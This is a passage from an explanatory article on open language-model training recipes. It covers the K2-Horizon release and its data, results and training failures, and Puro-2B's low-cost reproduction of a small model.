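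The weights came first. A day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found that the page for the largest model still promised its data, code and checkpoints for later, and that the linked pretraining datasets were not accessible. The institute's K2 Team describes the full release in a long report, *K2-Horizon* (2026):

| Model | Parameters active for each token | Pretraining tokens | Operations, by the usual estimate |
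|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| 375B, mixture of experts | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

All the models except the smallest then went through mid-training on about 1.9 trillion more tokens. Pretraining the 375B model took about two thirds as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and less than a quarter as much as V4-Pro. Pretraining the 32B model took twice as much compute as the 375B model, because the 32B model uses all its parameters for every token.

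Besides the final weights, the team published 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. It did not republish the datasets it took from other developers or its multilingual text. For mid-training and post-training, it released the programs that generate the data. Rerunning those programs would produce somewhat different text, so even with this release, no one could repeat the whole process exactly.

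The account of the data is far more detailed than anything Meta or DeepSeek has published. For example, the team had models solve about 250 million mathematics problems and looked at those that took longest. Most involved checking whether a large number was prime or finding its factors, though the team had expected to find the hardest problems. Such questions made up 4% of the problems but accounted for 59 to 70% of the solutions that ran over the length limit, depending on the model. The team also found that gpt-oss-120b ended 73% of the programming exercises it wrote with "Good luck!", and removed the phrase. A rival with only the weights would have to discover such flaws in its own data.

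The four models trained on 21.9 trillion tokens shared the same corpus, so outsiders can also compare their designs without differences in data affecting the results. The 36B model uses experts in attention as well. In each layer, a router picks four of 64 small networks to compute a token's attention values. This model trailed the 32B by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four tests at the end of pretraining, with about a seventh of the active parameters.

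### Where K2-Horizon's ingredients came from

The team took the layout of its models from published designs and did most of its original work on data and training:

| Ingredient | Source |
|---|---|
| Depth, width and attention heads of the 3.7B, 7B and 32B models | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| Expert layers | DeepSeek's design |
| Web text | Public crawls and NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets |
| About 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text | The team's own programs, running mainly gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B |
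| Fine-tuning examples | The team's own programs, running mainly Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Removal of test questions | A tool from Ai2, with changes |
| Data mixture, training software and most settings | The team |

OpenAI withheld its recipe for gpt-oss, but the K2 Team could still use the model to write most of K2-Horizon's synthetic text, including 3.2 trillion tokens of plans, legal memoranda, lesson plans and other texts based on retrieved web pages. This is distillation on the scale of pretraining, so some of K2-Horizon's ability came from other companies' models. A rival that copied the recipe would also gain the finished text, which it can download without running gpt-oss.

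The K2 Team didn't check most of this text for correctness, arguing that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and that discarding it would make the data less varied. The models' strong mathematics scores suggest that this did little harm, but the team didn't train a second large model on checked solutions for comparison.

### K2-Horizon's results

The team compared the 375B model with four open-weight and three closed models. These are its scores beside those of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which is twice as large, and two closed models:

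| Test | K2-Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| MCPMark (using software tools) | 67.7 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 65.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a terminal) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
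| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 16.9 |

K2-Horizon is competitive at using tools but clearly behind at expert science. The comparison leaves out Kimi K3 and the most capable closed models. Moonshot reported 88.3 for K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 18 points above K2-Horizon.

The smaller models had mixed results. The 7B solved 72.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B solved 50.8%. But Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, beat the 32B on seven of nine measures, including Terminal-Bench by 79.8 to 62.6. The 32B has the same depth and width as an older Qwen model, but it was trained without whatever Alibaba has since learned about data and training. The K2 Team also didn't use reinforcement learning on the 32B, which may explain part of the gap.

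### Puro-2B: an old target at a low price

In August 2026, Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University set themselves the much smaller goal of matching Qwen2-1.5B, a 2024 model, for less than $5,090 by training on consumer RTX 5090 graphics cards. They succeeded with a run of 919 billion tokens that cost about $4,400. A second version, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens for about $6,900, came close to the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both comparisons use average scores on 15 tests.

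Most of Puro-2B's ingredients were public. The model uses Qwen3-1.7B's layout with one small change, and its training software builds on NVIDIA's Megatron Core. Its 8-bit arithmetic follows DeepSeek-V3's method of scaling numbers in small groups. In Puro-2B's tests, the 8-bit arithmetic made training 1.36 times as fast, or 1.34 times after allowing for a slight loss of quality.

The optimizer, MuonH, is a published variant of Muon that keeps the length R of a weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) constant. If U is Muon's proposed update, rescaled to length 1, and η the learning rate, each step computes:

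W − η × R × U, then rescales the result to length R

With a learning rate of η = 0.01, every step moves the matrix by 1% of its length. Under ordinary Muon, the same learning rate has a smaller relative effect as the matrix grows, so the effective rate drifts during training.

In the second phase of the $6,900 run, the group also sorted the documents within each source that had quality scores, so that the model read the best ones last. It held the learning rate constant near the end so that those documents still had a strong effect, and it averaged six late checkpoints. According to the group's fitted curve, reaching the same result with randomly ordered data would have cost 2.4 times as much, or about $16,500.

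These prices cover only the compute for the final run, not failed runs, experiments, data preparation or salaries. The group calculated them at 31 cents per GPU-hour, a rate it estimated from hardware and electricity costs over five years. An investment firm supplied computing resources.

Puro-2B shows that a university group can reproduce a two-year-old small model cheaply, but building a frontier model is a different task. The group knew its target was achievable and could choose among methods that larger laboratories had tested. It could also compare 8-bit and 16-bit training on a model almost as large as the final one. The K2 Team, by contrast, compared its data mixtures on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and had to extrapolate to much larger ones. V4-Pro's pretraining took more than 500 times as much compute as Puro-2B's, and nobody had published a finished recipe for a model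 like it.

### Which parts others have reused

Developers seem to reuse open recipes mostly in parts. Ai2 released its tool for finding test questions in training data along with OLMo 3. The K2 Team changed the tool to require longer matches and delete the documents it finds, then used it to remove almost 100,000 documents from its own data. K2-Horizon and the German-English model mentioned earlier both used NVIDIA's open datasets. The K2 Team first removed text written by Llama and one large Qwen model, probably because of those models' licences.

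Neither the K2 Team nor the Puro-2B group repeated another developer's full training run. Developers have little reason to do so except for research. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating SmolLM3's training would cost $719,000, and anyone can download the finished model for free. A developer that wants a better model has more use for whichever dataset or tool it lacks.

### What still went wrong

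A team can have trouble following even its own recipe. Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues put OLMo 3's training at about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, including crashes. At the speed they give for the 32B model, their GPUs could have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens during the main pretraining stage. They processed 5.5 trillion, so crashes and other slowdowns took up roughly a fifth of the time. The team also lost at least one of about five days of reinforcement learning.

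K2-Horizon's largest model had more serious problems. The team rewound its pretraining by more than 250 steps on 40 occasions. Near step 199,555, the error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed within a few steps of it. Restarting from step 196,000 got the model past that point, but then the error began jumping near step 200,520. The software restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times before the team tried step 200,000, which worked.

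The logs record all this. Another team can learn from them that restarting close to a failure may repeat it, but not why these particular steps were dangerous or how far back to restart.

Training runs that follow the same recipe can also run into different difficulties. The 7B and 32B models were trained on the same batches of text in the same order, yet the team had to rewind the 7B 43 times and the 32B 13 times. Some changes don't show up as a jump in the training error. During the 3.7B model's mid-training, its MMLU-Pro score fell by about 28 points and recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. The team published intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can look for the cause.

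### Would a full recipe close the gap?

If weights leave out so much, it is natural to think that a full recipe would let any well-funded company catch up. One problem is that a recipe suits a particular scale. The K2 Team considered three data mixtures, two of which show the difficulty clearly:

| Mixture | Score measured at 1.5 billion parameters | Score predicted at 31 billion |
|---|---|---|
| More web text | 36.6 | 57.4 |
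| More instructions and worked answers | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The second mixture helps a small model quickly, but its benefit levels off, while a larger model can keep learning from varied web text. The team therefore chose the mixture that had done worst in its small runs. It never trained a large model on the others, so the reversal is still a prediction, and the expected difference is only about two points. Still, a small laboratory that copied this choice for a 1.5-billion-parameter model would probably have done better with the mixture the team rejected.

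Complete recipes can also differ. For their 32-billion-parameter models, Ai2 used a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and the K2 Team used 0.00015, a quarter as much. Developers often raise the learning rate when they use larger batches, but the K2 Team used the lower rate with batches more than twice as large as Ai2's. Both runs produced good models, presumably because other settings differed too. A company that combined one team's learning rate with the other's design could easily ruin a training run.

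Some parts of a recipe work only on certain machines. NVIDIA's software stops its consumer cards from exchanging data directly. The Puro-2B group changed the driver to allow this within a machine. A second change more than doubled the speed of one common operation across three machines, but NVIDIA's licence terms prevent the group from publishing it. Others can train without the second change, though more slowly.

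Recipes also become outdated. K2-Horizon's largest model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's general index, 30 points more than the institute's previous model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). A rival that had followed the previous recipe perfectly would have built a model that scored about 17.

K2-Horizon also provides the best answer to these doubts, because the team published methods for choosing settings as well as the settings themselves. It set the peak learning rate roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters active for each token. This rule lowers the rate from 0.0003 at 7 billion parameters to about 0.00014 at 32 billion, where the team used 0.00015. When the team scaled the other settings along with the learning rate, the error curves of four models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters had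 almost the same shape.

A rival can apply the team's method for choosing a mixture to its own data. For each candidate mixture, the team trained 33 small models, which together took less than 1% of the compute it used to pretrain its largest model. The team also used small models to test other developers' recipes. It had planned to use batches about as large as DeepSeek-V3's, but halved the size after testing a scaled-down version on small models.

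The institute used such methods, and less pretraining compute than DeepSeek had used for V3, to build a model that beats some larger open-weight models and some closed ones at certain agent tasks. This is strong evidence that open recipes are useful for more than small or outdated models. But the institute had already trained earlier models, and it had to make thousands of small decisions that no published recipe could settle for its data and machines. It also relied on text from some of the best open-weight models available. A newcomer with the same files and enough GPUs could probably reach a similar level much sooner than without the files, but would still be well behind Kimi K3.
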